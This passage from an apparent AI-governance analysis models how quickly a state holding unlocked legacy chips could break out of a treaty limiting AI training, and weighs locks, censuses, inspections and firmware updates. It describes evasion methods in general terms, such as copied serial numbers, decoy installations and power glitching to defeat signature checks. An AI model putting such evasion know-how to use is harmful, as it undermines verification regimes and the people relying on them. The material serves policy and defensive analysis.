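Companies mostly rent chips by the hour, so these shares of spending are also rough shares of chip time. If a state also had to repeat all the research, a final run of one week would mean 32 to 75 days of work for the same fleet.

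A state that follows others could probably skip some of that research by reading published papers, training on a leading model's outputs, or learning that an approach works. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. The state could also do much of the research before the breakout, especially if the agreement allowed small experiments. The illustration therefore counts only the final run, which gives the other parties the least time.

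The remaining inputs follow from earlier estimates. The annual survival rate is 0.93, slightly below the middle value of 0.95 to allow for chips that owners sell or lose. The state's total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and all the new chips have locks. D is 180 days, an assumed figure that doesn't describe any real design.

### A state with two million H100e

The fleet delivers 2 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 8 × 10²⁰, useful operations per second. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ operations take 625,000 seconds, or 7.2 days. Each year the number of operations required (C) grows fivefold and the old fleet shrinks by 7%, so the old chips alone take 5/0.93, or about 5.4, times as long as the year before.

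The last column of the table shows how long the state would need if it had the same protected chips but no legacy chips.

| Years after the mandate date | Operations needed (C) | Legacy chips alone | All chips | Protected chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 days | 7 days | no chips yet |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 39 days | 39 days | 203 days |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 209 days | 184 days | 214 days |
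| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 1,120 days | 229 days | 241 days |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 6,040 days | 292 days | 298 days |

Legacy chips save the state 164 days in year 1, 30 in year 2, 12 in year 3 and 6 in year 4. They therefore lose most of their value for a frontier-sized run between the first and second anniversaries of the mandate, even though 86% of them still work at the second anniversary.

The date on which the lock starts to matter has a simple formula. If T₀ is the legacy-only time on the mandate date and h is the annual growth factor of C, the legacy-only time reaches D after

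t = ln(D/T₀)/ln(h/s) years.

With h at 5 months and s at 0.93, breakout time using the old chips rises from 7.2 days (T₀) to 180 days (D) in 1.9 years (t). Doubling D would add five months to t, and halving the old fleet would remove five.

The week in year 0 is a theoretical minimum. Training steps have to run in sequence, so doubling the number of chips doesn't always halve the time. The state would also need time to clear other work off the machines, test the combined system and fix failures. An extra month for all this would raise the first two legacy-only times to 37 and 69 days, still far below D.

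No sensible government would start a run that took 1,120 days. Epoch AI estimates that a training run stops being worthwhile after about 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months), because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake it.

A state in breakout couldn't buy better unlocked chips, so it would gain from waiting only if algorithms improved. If they improve threefold a year, Epoch AI's central rate, the same reasoning limits a useful run to about 11 months. The 209-day run falls within that limit. The 1,120-day figure exceeds it, which suggests that the old chips alone are no longer enough for a frontier run.

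### The same calculation for 2027

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and later models have probably used much more computing. Epoch AI notes that data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs has been scarce since early 2025, so the current value of C has to be estimated. Running 200,000 H100e for three months in 8-bit, at 40% of peak, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, and several developers could easily spare that many chips. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give 5.6 × 10²⁷ by January 2027.

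China's stock would also have grown by then, to about 5 million H100e if it kept a tenth of the world total.

| Mandate in January 2027, 5 million H100e | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Lock starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 days | 37 days | 201 days | after 1.9 years |
| C = 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 32 days | 174 days | 937 days | after 1.0 year |

These times count only legacy chips. With the smaller run, the newer figures almost exactly match the original illustration, because C and the stock have both grown about 2.5-fold. With the larger run, the lock starts to matter nearly a year sooner.

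A later mandate would leave many more old chips, but a frontier run would also be larger. If C kept growing fivefold a year and China's stock reached 34 million H100e by January 2029, the legacy-only time on that date would be between four weeks and four months. Waiting would lengthen this time only if C grew faster than the stock. If both grew at the same rate, the time would stay at its 2027 level, and if the target were fixed, every year of delay would shorten it.

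### Subtracting detection and response

The next table subtracts the other parties' assumed delay in stopping a breach from the breakout times in the illustration. In the fast case, they need 30 days to detect the breach and 60 to respond. In the slow case, they need about 210 days in total, as in the first example, where detection took four months and the response three.

| Years after the mandate date | Breakout time | Margin, fast case (90 days) | Margin, slow case (210 days) |
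|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | −83 days | −203 days |
| 1 | 39 days | −51 days | −171 days |
| 2 | 184 days | 94 days | −26 days |
| 3 | 229 days | 139 days | 19 days |
| 4 | 292 days | 202 days | 82 days |

The margin first turns positive about 1.5 years after the mandate date in the fast case and about 2.6 years after it in the slow case. In the fast case, this happens before the lock has any effect, because a frontier run has by then grown too large for the old chips.

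An open breakout is detected almost immediately, because the state announces it or expels the inspectors. The other parties then have the whole breakout time to respond, but a 60-day response would still come too late in years 0 and 1.

A secret breakout takes longer to notice, but secrecy limits how many chips the state can use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody hides them. If a state tries to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

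A hidden site with 100,000 H100e would need 145 days for the run in year 0 and 778 days for the larger run in year 1. A site with 10,000 would need four years even in year 0. A single hidden site therefore threatens a frontier limit mainly in the first year. Many hidden sites could do more if the state could link them without attracting attention.

Gan's model helps show how much monitoring such short times would require. If inspectors discover a breach at a constant rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating. With a 12-month window, inspectors would have that chance even if they took 31 months on average to discover a breach.

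The average would have to fall to 3.3 months for the 39-day breakout of year 1, and to 19 days for the 7-day breakout of year 0. Both figures assume that the other side responds instantly. Even with this level of deterrence, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

In Gan's example, the two countries would pay for enough monitoring only if the window were at least 6.89 months. In the illustration, the state's window grows past that length about 2.6 years after the mandate date. Gan's window, by contrast, shrinks below it after 18.9 months, because the frontier stays fixed while the follower's unlocked computing grows.

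### Changing one input at a time

The table varies the stock and the defeat time by a factor of 2.5 in each direction, then uses two slower growth rates for C. The smaller stock, 800,000 H100e, comes from the earlier example of how much a state could seize and connect. The same reduction applies to the state's protected chips.

| Change | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Lock starts to matter |
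|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 39 days | 184 days | 229 days | after 1.9 years |
| Stock of 0.8 million H100e | 18 | 97 | 227 | 315 | after 1.4 years |
| Stock of 5 million H100e | 3 | 16 | 84 | 194 | after 2.5 years |
| D of 72 days | 7 | 39 | 91 | 126 | after 1.4 years |
| D of 450 days | 7 | 39 | 209 | 485 | after 2.5 years |
| C grows 3.6-fold a year | 7 | 28 | 108 | 192 | after 2.4 years |
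| C grows 2.5-fold a year | 7 | 19 | 52 | 141 | after 3.3 years |

The growth of C has the largest effect on how long the old chips remain the fastest route. Halving it from fivefold to 2.5-fold postpones the date when the lock starts to matter by 16 months, while changing the stock or D by a factor of 2.5 moves that date by less than seven months. Of these three factors, only the usable stock affects breakout time in year 0. By year 3, D has the largest effect.

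The survival rate of the old chips matters much less. If a quarter of them failed each year, the date when the lock starts to matter would come less than three months earlier.

C may well stop growing fivefold a year. Part of its past growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop lengthening, C would grow about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

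The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's stock triples, would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow to the pace of the whole stock, which is the 2.5-fold case in the table.

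Recent evidence is mixed on how fast AI developers' use of computing is growing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training computing than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 40% more computing in 2025, the amount of computing would have grown about 2.5-fold. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that spending on computing, including for running models for customers, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

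Growth of 2.5- to 4-fold therefore looks more likely than fivefold by the end of the decade. The old chips would then remain the fastest route to breakout for two to three years after the mandate, rather than just under two.

### What the early years require

During the first year or so, better locks can't produce a positive margin. To get one, the other parties have to detect and respond faster, or reduce the number of old chips that the state can use. For breakout to take 90 days in year 0, the state could have no more than about 160,000 H100e of usable old chips, or 8% of the original 2 million. In year 1 the limit would be 800,000 H100e, less than half of the surviving chips. By year 2, the state could keep using all the surviving old chips and breakout would still take at least 90 days.

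Aarne and Petrie propose random on-site inspections of registered older chips, to check that the owner still has them and hasn't built them into a powerful unregistered cluster. They also suggest tighter limits on unprotected clusters if oversight works poorly. In the formula, inspections shorten detection time and cluster limits lower rL. Both can help from the first day.

Limits on old chips wouldn't be enough if the response were slow. Even with no old chips, the state would need 203 days to break out in year 1, so a 210-day response would arrive a week late. The other parties would also need a longer defeat time or a faster response.

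Stronger locks add more to breakout time in later years. Doubling D from 180 to 360 days adds nothing in year 1, 25 days in year 2 and 171 days in year 3. Designers can't wait until year 3 to strengthen the locks, because a chip's hardware is fixed when it leaves the factory.

Suppose the first year's protected chips had such weak features that the state could use them from the first day of a breakout, while later chips had 180-day locks. In year 2, the state could finish the run in 78 days using the old chips and the weakly protected ones, compared with 184 days if all the new chips had the stronger lock. By year 3, the difference would be only 16 days. Starting with a simple feature would add roughly a year to the period in which the margin depends on inspection and limits on unlocked chips.

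## When the route stays open or widens

Old chips lose their value for breakout within a few years only if forbidden work keeps needing more computing power and the world keeps adding chips with governance features. An agreement could undo the first condition by targeting a fixed capability instead of whatever is newest, and the second by halting growth in the chip supply. A country that can't buy new chips would also keep a mostly unprotected fleet, even as unprotected chips became a smaller share of the world's total.

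If the number of operations required (C) grows fivefold a year, as in the breakout illustration, the time the old chips need to perform them multiplies by 5.4 each year. If C stays constant, that time grows by only 7.5% a year. If C falls by more than 7% a year, the time shrinks, even though chips keep failing.

### A fixed danger and better algorithms

A model that can help someone design a biological weapon will be as dangerous in 2032 as in 2027 unless defences improve, but developers will need less computing power to produce it. Researchers usually call this reduction algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it may come from better data.

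The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it over several years, and see how fast their training compute fell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, tried this on models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a 16-fold annual fall from the median of the fitted lines and a 60-fold fall from a weighted average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar direct check to test its statistical estimates. The older standard figure, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is a threefold fall a year.

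| Estimate | Annual fall in training computing | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because few developers publish their training computing, so each trend line is often fitted to only a handful of models. Such small samples can give implausible results. In one comparison from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing, which implies that the computing needed for a given performance falls 5¹²-fold a year. Epoch AI also doubts its own best guess of tenfold progress a year. That rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient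 as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

A state in breakout might progress faster than frontier developers because it can copy existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing. Distillation helps only if a stronger model exists and the state can access its outputs, so the higher estimates are more relevant to abilities that someone else already has.

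A threefold annual fall is a cautious assumption. For the state with 2 million H100e of legacy chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes 7.2 days at the start, 2.6 days after one year and less than a day after two. The locks on newer chips never matter, because the old chips always finish the run first.

Saving a few days would change little, because preparing the chips might take a month anyway. How few chips the state would need matters more. The table gives the number of H100e that could finish the run in 90 days.

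| Years after the mandate date | C halves each year | C falls 3-fold | C falls 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 54,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 160 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 660 | 2 |

If the computing needed for the run falls threefold each year, a site with just under 10,000 H100e, small enough for satellites to miss, could after two years finish the run in 161 days, and after three years in 54 days. Its owner would have to replace failed chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) expects limits based on computing to become unworkable if one consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 could complete this run in 90 days after about 11 years of threefold annual falls, or about five years of tenfold ones.

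The later rows are less reliable because savings may be smaller in smaller runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, but by only 6.3 in a run of 10¹⁵. If other improvements behave like this, C would fall more slowly as the required run got smaller.

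If the danger threshold stays fixed, a route that was closed on the mandate date could also open later. Suppose the forbidden ability needs 100 times as much computing as Grok 4 did. The 2 million H100e would take 723 days at first, too long for a sensible breakout. With threefold progress each year, they would take 259 days after one year, 93 after two and 33 after three. A lock that takes 180 days to defeat could therefore slow the state only during about the first 16 months. With a moving frontier, locks instead become useful only after a year or two.

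Running a dangerous model also takes less computing power as algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared the prices of open models over time, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. An old chip could therefore run more copies of a model with a given ability each year, which would partly offset its weakness at agent work.

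### Governing only the moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie think hardware governance can still work as improvements reduce the computing that a given AI ability needs, because those improvements also help the leaders train larger models and use them to build defences. If each ability becomes less dangerous as it comes to need less computing, an agreement can raise its limits as the frontier advances and rely on ordinary defences against older abilities.

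This is a good answer to many kinds of misuse. If a leading developer's model can find a flaw in widely used software, the developer can help repair it before a weaker model finds the same flaw. But the defence has to be in place before the ability reaches the old chips, and there may be little time. Suppose the leader's training run is 27 times as large as the largest run the legacy fleet can manage. If C falls threefold a year, the fleet can reproduce the result after three years. If C falls tenfold a year, that takes 17 months, and at 50-fold it takes ten months. A software company can release a repair within ten months, but a government probably couldn't build and stock vaccine factories in that time.

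The leaders also have to be willing to share their defences. A country could be far ahead in AI and still leave its neighbours' hospitals or power grids exposed. The agreement also has to let the leaders keep advancing, since a halt would stop development of the stronger models that are supposed to provide the protection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this approach for the most dangerous systems. It argues that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers' models may for a time be able to break into critical systems that nobody has strengthened yet.

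The objection is strongest when one success would do irreversible harm. A defence that stops 90% of ordinary cyberattacks prevents most of the damage. But a defence with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt to create a system that could permanently disempower humanity leaves a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. As C falls, more states and groups could make such an attempt.

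Aarne and Petrie could reply that a rogue system trained on old chips would face much stronger systems. That is reassuring only if people can control the stronger systems. The draft treaty is based on the view that nobody yet knows how to do this, which makes the leaders' models the main danger. The two sides disagree more about whether anyone can safely be at the frontier than about computing power.

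Aarne and Petrie also treat the moving frontier as only a partial answer. They want the parties to review the limits continually and tighten those on unprotected clusters if the models that fit on them prove more dangerous than expected. They accept that even small amounts of computing might threaten international security.

Raising the limit can't remove a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it might have no way to prove this to other governments. A state that kept one copy would not need to train the model again. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained rather than try to contain them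 afterwards. He works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so his work and the treaty are not independent sources, but the point about copying doesn't depend on one's view of a halt.

### Limits on chip production and training

An agreement that stops AI from advancing could also stop the growth in capacity that dilutes the share provided by legacy chips. If factories may only replace chips that fail, the world's total capacity stays constant, and the legacy share after t years is sᵗ, where s is the annual survival rate. With s at 0.9, legacy chips would still provide 59% of capacity after five years.

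| Production after the mandate date (s = 0.9) | Legacy share after 5 years | Legacy capacity still working | Time to reach a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.6% | 59% | 2.3 years |
| Total grows 10% a year | 37% | 59% | 11.5 years |
| Replacement only | 59% | 59% | 22 years |
| No new chips at all | 100% | 59% | never |

In the last row nobody makes protected chips, so the legacy share stays at 100% while the stock shrinks. If production stopped a few years after the mandate date, the share would stay roughly at its level when production stopped, provided old and new chips failed at the same rate. The amount of old capacity is the same in every row. A cap on production doesn't make old chips last longer, and it can slow breakout even though the legacy share stays high.

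This example again uses the target that needs 100 times as much computing as Grok 4, but this time C doesn't change. The state has the same legacy stock, survival rate and 180-day lock as in the breakout illustration. Its position after three years depends on how many protected chips it was allowed to add.

| Rule for new chips | Legacy share after 3 years | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 5% | 217 days |
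| Replacement only | 80% | 759 days |

Under the cap, the state has far less computing power on locked chips. A negotiator who judged the two rules by legacy share would prefer the one that leaves less time to respond. But the cap doesn't help with a smaller target, because the old chips can finish before the locks matter.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of the estimated total used to train Grok 4. It would also ban further training of older models if that training used more than 10²³ operations. Monitored factories could keep making chips, but the council that runs the agreement, at first the United States and China, could cap annual output. The cap would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and modestly expand the supply, while stopping a country from building up enough chips for a quick breakout.

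Its authors argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore don't count on new chips outnumbering the old ones, and would gather even fairly small clusters into monitored sites. They acknowledge the objection that leaving chips in existence keeps breakout time short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors chose the milder plan so that people could keep using today's models.

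Old chips lose relevance partly because frontier training runs keep growing, and a ban on frontier training would stop that growth. A violator would then only need to match or slightly exceed the frozen frontier. If a ban on research also froze algorithms, 2 million H100e would need 7.2 days for a run the size of Grok 4's at the start of the halt and 10.4 days after five years. Secret research that improved efficiency by more than about 7.5% a year would cancel this small increase in training time.

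A halt might itself slow the research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computing, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most measured progress. Some inventions save more computing at larger scales, so their benefits appear to grow as developers enlarge their runs. If runs stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the results for 10²³ are extrapolations. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and it thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A halt would probably slow progress, perhaps by a lot, but it seems unlikely to stop it without enforceable limits on research.

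AI systems that do research could widen the route by letting old chips do more. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, roughly the position of a state limited to its old chips. The chips run automated researchers, whose discoveries let the same chips do more research. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI learns to do new research tasks quickly enough and becomes efficient enough at the tasks it can already do. This happens in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

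The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it may overstate what a state with a limited stock could do. Old Hopper chips are also relatively poor at running agents. Still, a state could use its legacy chips to find better algorithms, then start the forbidden run once those algorithms had reduced the computing it required. Inspectors looking only for large training runs would miss the search for algorithms.

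A government that expects a halt also has a reason to buy chips beforehand. Barnett warns that states may stockpile them to keep some unmonitored capacity. An announced date for a mandate or production cap would give them a deadline for buying, so a long gap between signature and enforcement could enlarge the stock the agreement is meant to limit.

### A country that cannot buy new chips

A country under export controls may add few protected chips while the rest of the world adds many. China is the clearest case. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count its accelerators by source:

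| Source | Estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the rented chips, about 1.8 million remain, close to the 2 million in the breakout illustration. The number of smuggled chips is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because official sales records would cover these chips poorly, an inspector who relied on the records might miss a quarter to a third of the stock inside China.

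Huawei's new production is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Some of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

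Suppose China joins a mandate at the start of 2027 with 3 million H100e of legacy chips, roughly its 2025 stock plus a year of domestic production. Its factories then put governance features in every new chip, but it can't import chips. The next table compares its legacy share with the world's, using a survival rate of 0.93 for both. The lowest output in the table, 250,000 H100e a year, is about 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

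| Years after the mandate date | World, total grows 2.5-fold a year | China, 250,000 H100e a year | China, 900,000 a year | China, 900,000 rising by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 14% | 84% | 60% | 54% |
| 3 | 5% | 78% | 49% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 66% | 35% | 16% |

After three years, old chips would provide a twentieth of the world's capacity but between a third and four-fifths of China's. If Chinese memory production expands as planned, the last column may be the most accurate. Even then, old chips' share of capacity after five years would be more than 20 times as high in China as in the world as a whole.

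Locks have less effect on such a country. Suppose a frontier run needs 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in January 2027, and that this requirement grows fivefold each year. In January 2029, if China had added 900,000 H100e a year, it would need 273 days to break out with a 180-day lock and 335 days with a 360-day lock. If its fleet had instead grown 2.5-fold a year, the longer lock would raise breakout time from 201 days to 335. Being cut off from new chips thus makes a country slower to reach the frontier, but it also roughly halves the delay that a longer lock adds, from 134 days to 62 in this example.

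Imported chips can help or harm, depending on when they arrive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026, more computing power than China could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If they arrived before the mandate, they would double the legacy stock from 3 million to 6 million H100e. The same number of locked chips delivered just after the mandate would halve the legacy share without adding to the legacy stock. Export controls therefore help to keep the route narrow before the mandate. Afterwards they keep the legacy share high, though they also limit what the country could do if it defeated the locks.

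Being behind the frontier offers much less protection against a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile puts the company's Inner Mongolia site at about 81,000 H100e. In theory, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, reaching the same capability would take two months a year later and about three weeks the year after. Huawei's less mature software would probably lengthen all these times. The site's computing equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so a hidden 10-megawatt site with the same chips would hold only about 5,000 H100e, half Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for that much power.

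If China stayed outside the mandate, its new chips would be unlocked too. Huawei would have made them after the mandate date, so they would not count as legacy chips, but they would let China start forbidden work at once, just as legacy chips would. At 900,000 H100e a year, China's unlocked stock would double from 3 million to 6 million in five years, even as the world's legacy share fell below 1%.

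## Measures that would close the route sooner

Before old chips become obsolete, governments can register them, update their firmware, fit locks to them or take them away. Locks and removal slow any breakout, while registration and seals mainly help the other parties notice a secret one.

The table applies each measure to the breakout illustration, one year after the mandate date. The state then has about 1.9 million H100e of working legacy chips, which could finish a frontier-sized training run in 39 days. The other parties need 60 days to respond to an open breakout, and another 30 days to notice a secret one unless seals and cameras reveal the breach within a day. The lock times are invented, and each measure is assumed to be complete by the one-year mark.

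| Measure applied to the old chips | Breakout time | Margin, open breakout | Margin, secret breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 days | −21 days | −51 days |
| Seals and cameras on all | 39 | −21 | −22 |
| Firmware lock that holds for 30 days | 69 | 9 | −21 |
| Half removed | 78 | 18 | −12 |
| Retrofitted lock that holds for 90 days | 129 | 69 | 39 |
| 90% exchanged for protected chips | 188 | 128 | 98 |
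| 90% removed | 192 | 132 | 102 |

### A census of old chips

These measures can only work on known chips, so Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because a list costs little to maintain and makes it easier to tighten oversight later.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect very high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centres and already have to keep records for export controls. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, which partly supports this expectation. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100 equivalents.) They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

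Chip owners are easier to find than the chips themselves. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the same total, although it deliberately leaves out smaller sites. Officials conducting a census with legal powers could ask owners for the addresses where their chips are kept and compare the answers with sales records.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case that shows what such a comparison might find. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Inspectors could use the gap of about 50,000 to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips.

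Inspectors can test whether the register is accurate by checking a small random sample of chips. If 1% of the registered chips have disappeared, checking 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% have disappeared, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips are on the register.

But the inspector has to be sure of seeing the right chip. In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen quoted a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then sent them to China. Unannounced repeat visits would make both tricks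 harder.

Visits are also expensive. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends saving them for high-risk cases and warns that owners can stage video inspections or fake them with AI. A cheaper check measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server. Tavenner reports that researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method. Signal checks could keep a register up to date between visits, at least for chips that can prove their identity.

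Aarne and Petrie don't expect the census to cover every chip. A government could press its companies to falsify their records, and no search can prove that it has no secret data centre. The census is therefore least reliable when the government itself is planning to cheat.

Smaller data centres are also harder to detect. A building with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small site. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

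*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a faster timetable for larger clusters. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. The appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them. The longer period looks more realistic. The drafters admit that a staged search gives states more chances to hide chips, but it starts with the clusters that could finish a forbidden run soonest.

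### Why consumer GPUs could be exempt

Gaming processors can also run AI models, and Aarne and Petrie say the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips. They would probably still exempt gaming processors, but try to prevent stockpiling. They think there are too few of these processors for a large secret programme, and that anyone trying to buy a big share of the supply would attract attention. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably notice a state or major company using them on a large scale.

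If a good gaming card counts as 0.4 H100e, a state would need 400,000 of them to match 160,000 H100e, the stock that could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. The real number would be higher, because gaming cards have less memory and slower links than data-centre chips. The exemption for gaming cards therefore seems safe where frontier-sized runs are concerned.

Leaving consumer GPUs without governance features is less safe if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing power to reach each year. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could use consumer GPUs to fine-tune and run models, but expect protected hardware to keep the weights of powerful models out of their reach. Protected hardware wouldn't help with models whose weights are already public.

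They also doubt that a stricter rule would work. Recalling the cards that people already own would be impractical, so limits on new sales would do little to stop someone who needs only a few. They suggest one cheap measure, a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to sell most gamers hardware that is hard to use for anything but gaming.

### Firmware updates

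The fastest way to put a lock on an existing chip is to update its firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and manages its parts. Many accelerators already have secure boot, which accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some also support attestation, which lets a chip prove to a remote computer what software it is running.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes using security features to make existing chips require regularly renewed licences. The chips could support this within a year if they can check firmware signatures, block a return to older firmware and store data securely with the power off.

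Even a year is a long time to spend developing the update, because in the breakout illustration old chips are the fastest route for only the first 1.9 years after the mandate date. Manufacturers would have to write and test the update before then for it to help when breakout times are shortest.

The lock would also be fairly weak. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a common attack in which an attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can pass by mistake. A state would be a well-funded attacker with the chip in hand, and CNAS notes that manufacturers don't typically design commercial security features to resist such an attacker.

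A state might not have to break the lock, because owners can decline an update, as the draft treaty's appendix points out. Governments could bundle the update with important security patches, which would persuade many companies to install it, but a state could keep some chips offline and leave the old firmware on them. Inspectors would therefore have to check which version each chip was running. This is harder on older models. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Blackwell chips have more attestation features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations.

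Secure boot also means that outsiders can't write the update without the manufacturer's help. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location, but describes it as optional and not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about verification functions, as Tom's Hardware reported, so Chinese owners may be reluctant to install anything stronger. *Technical Options* suggests a way to partly bypass the chip designer, because other companies make some of the programmable parts around an accelerator.

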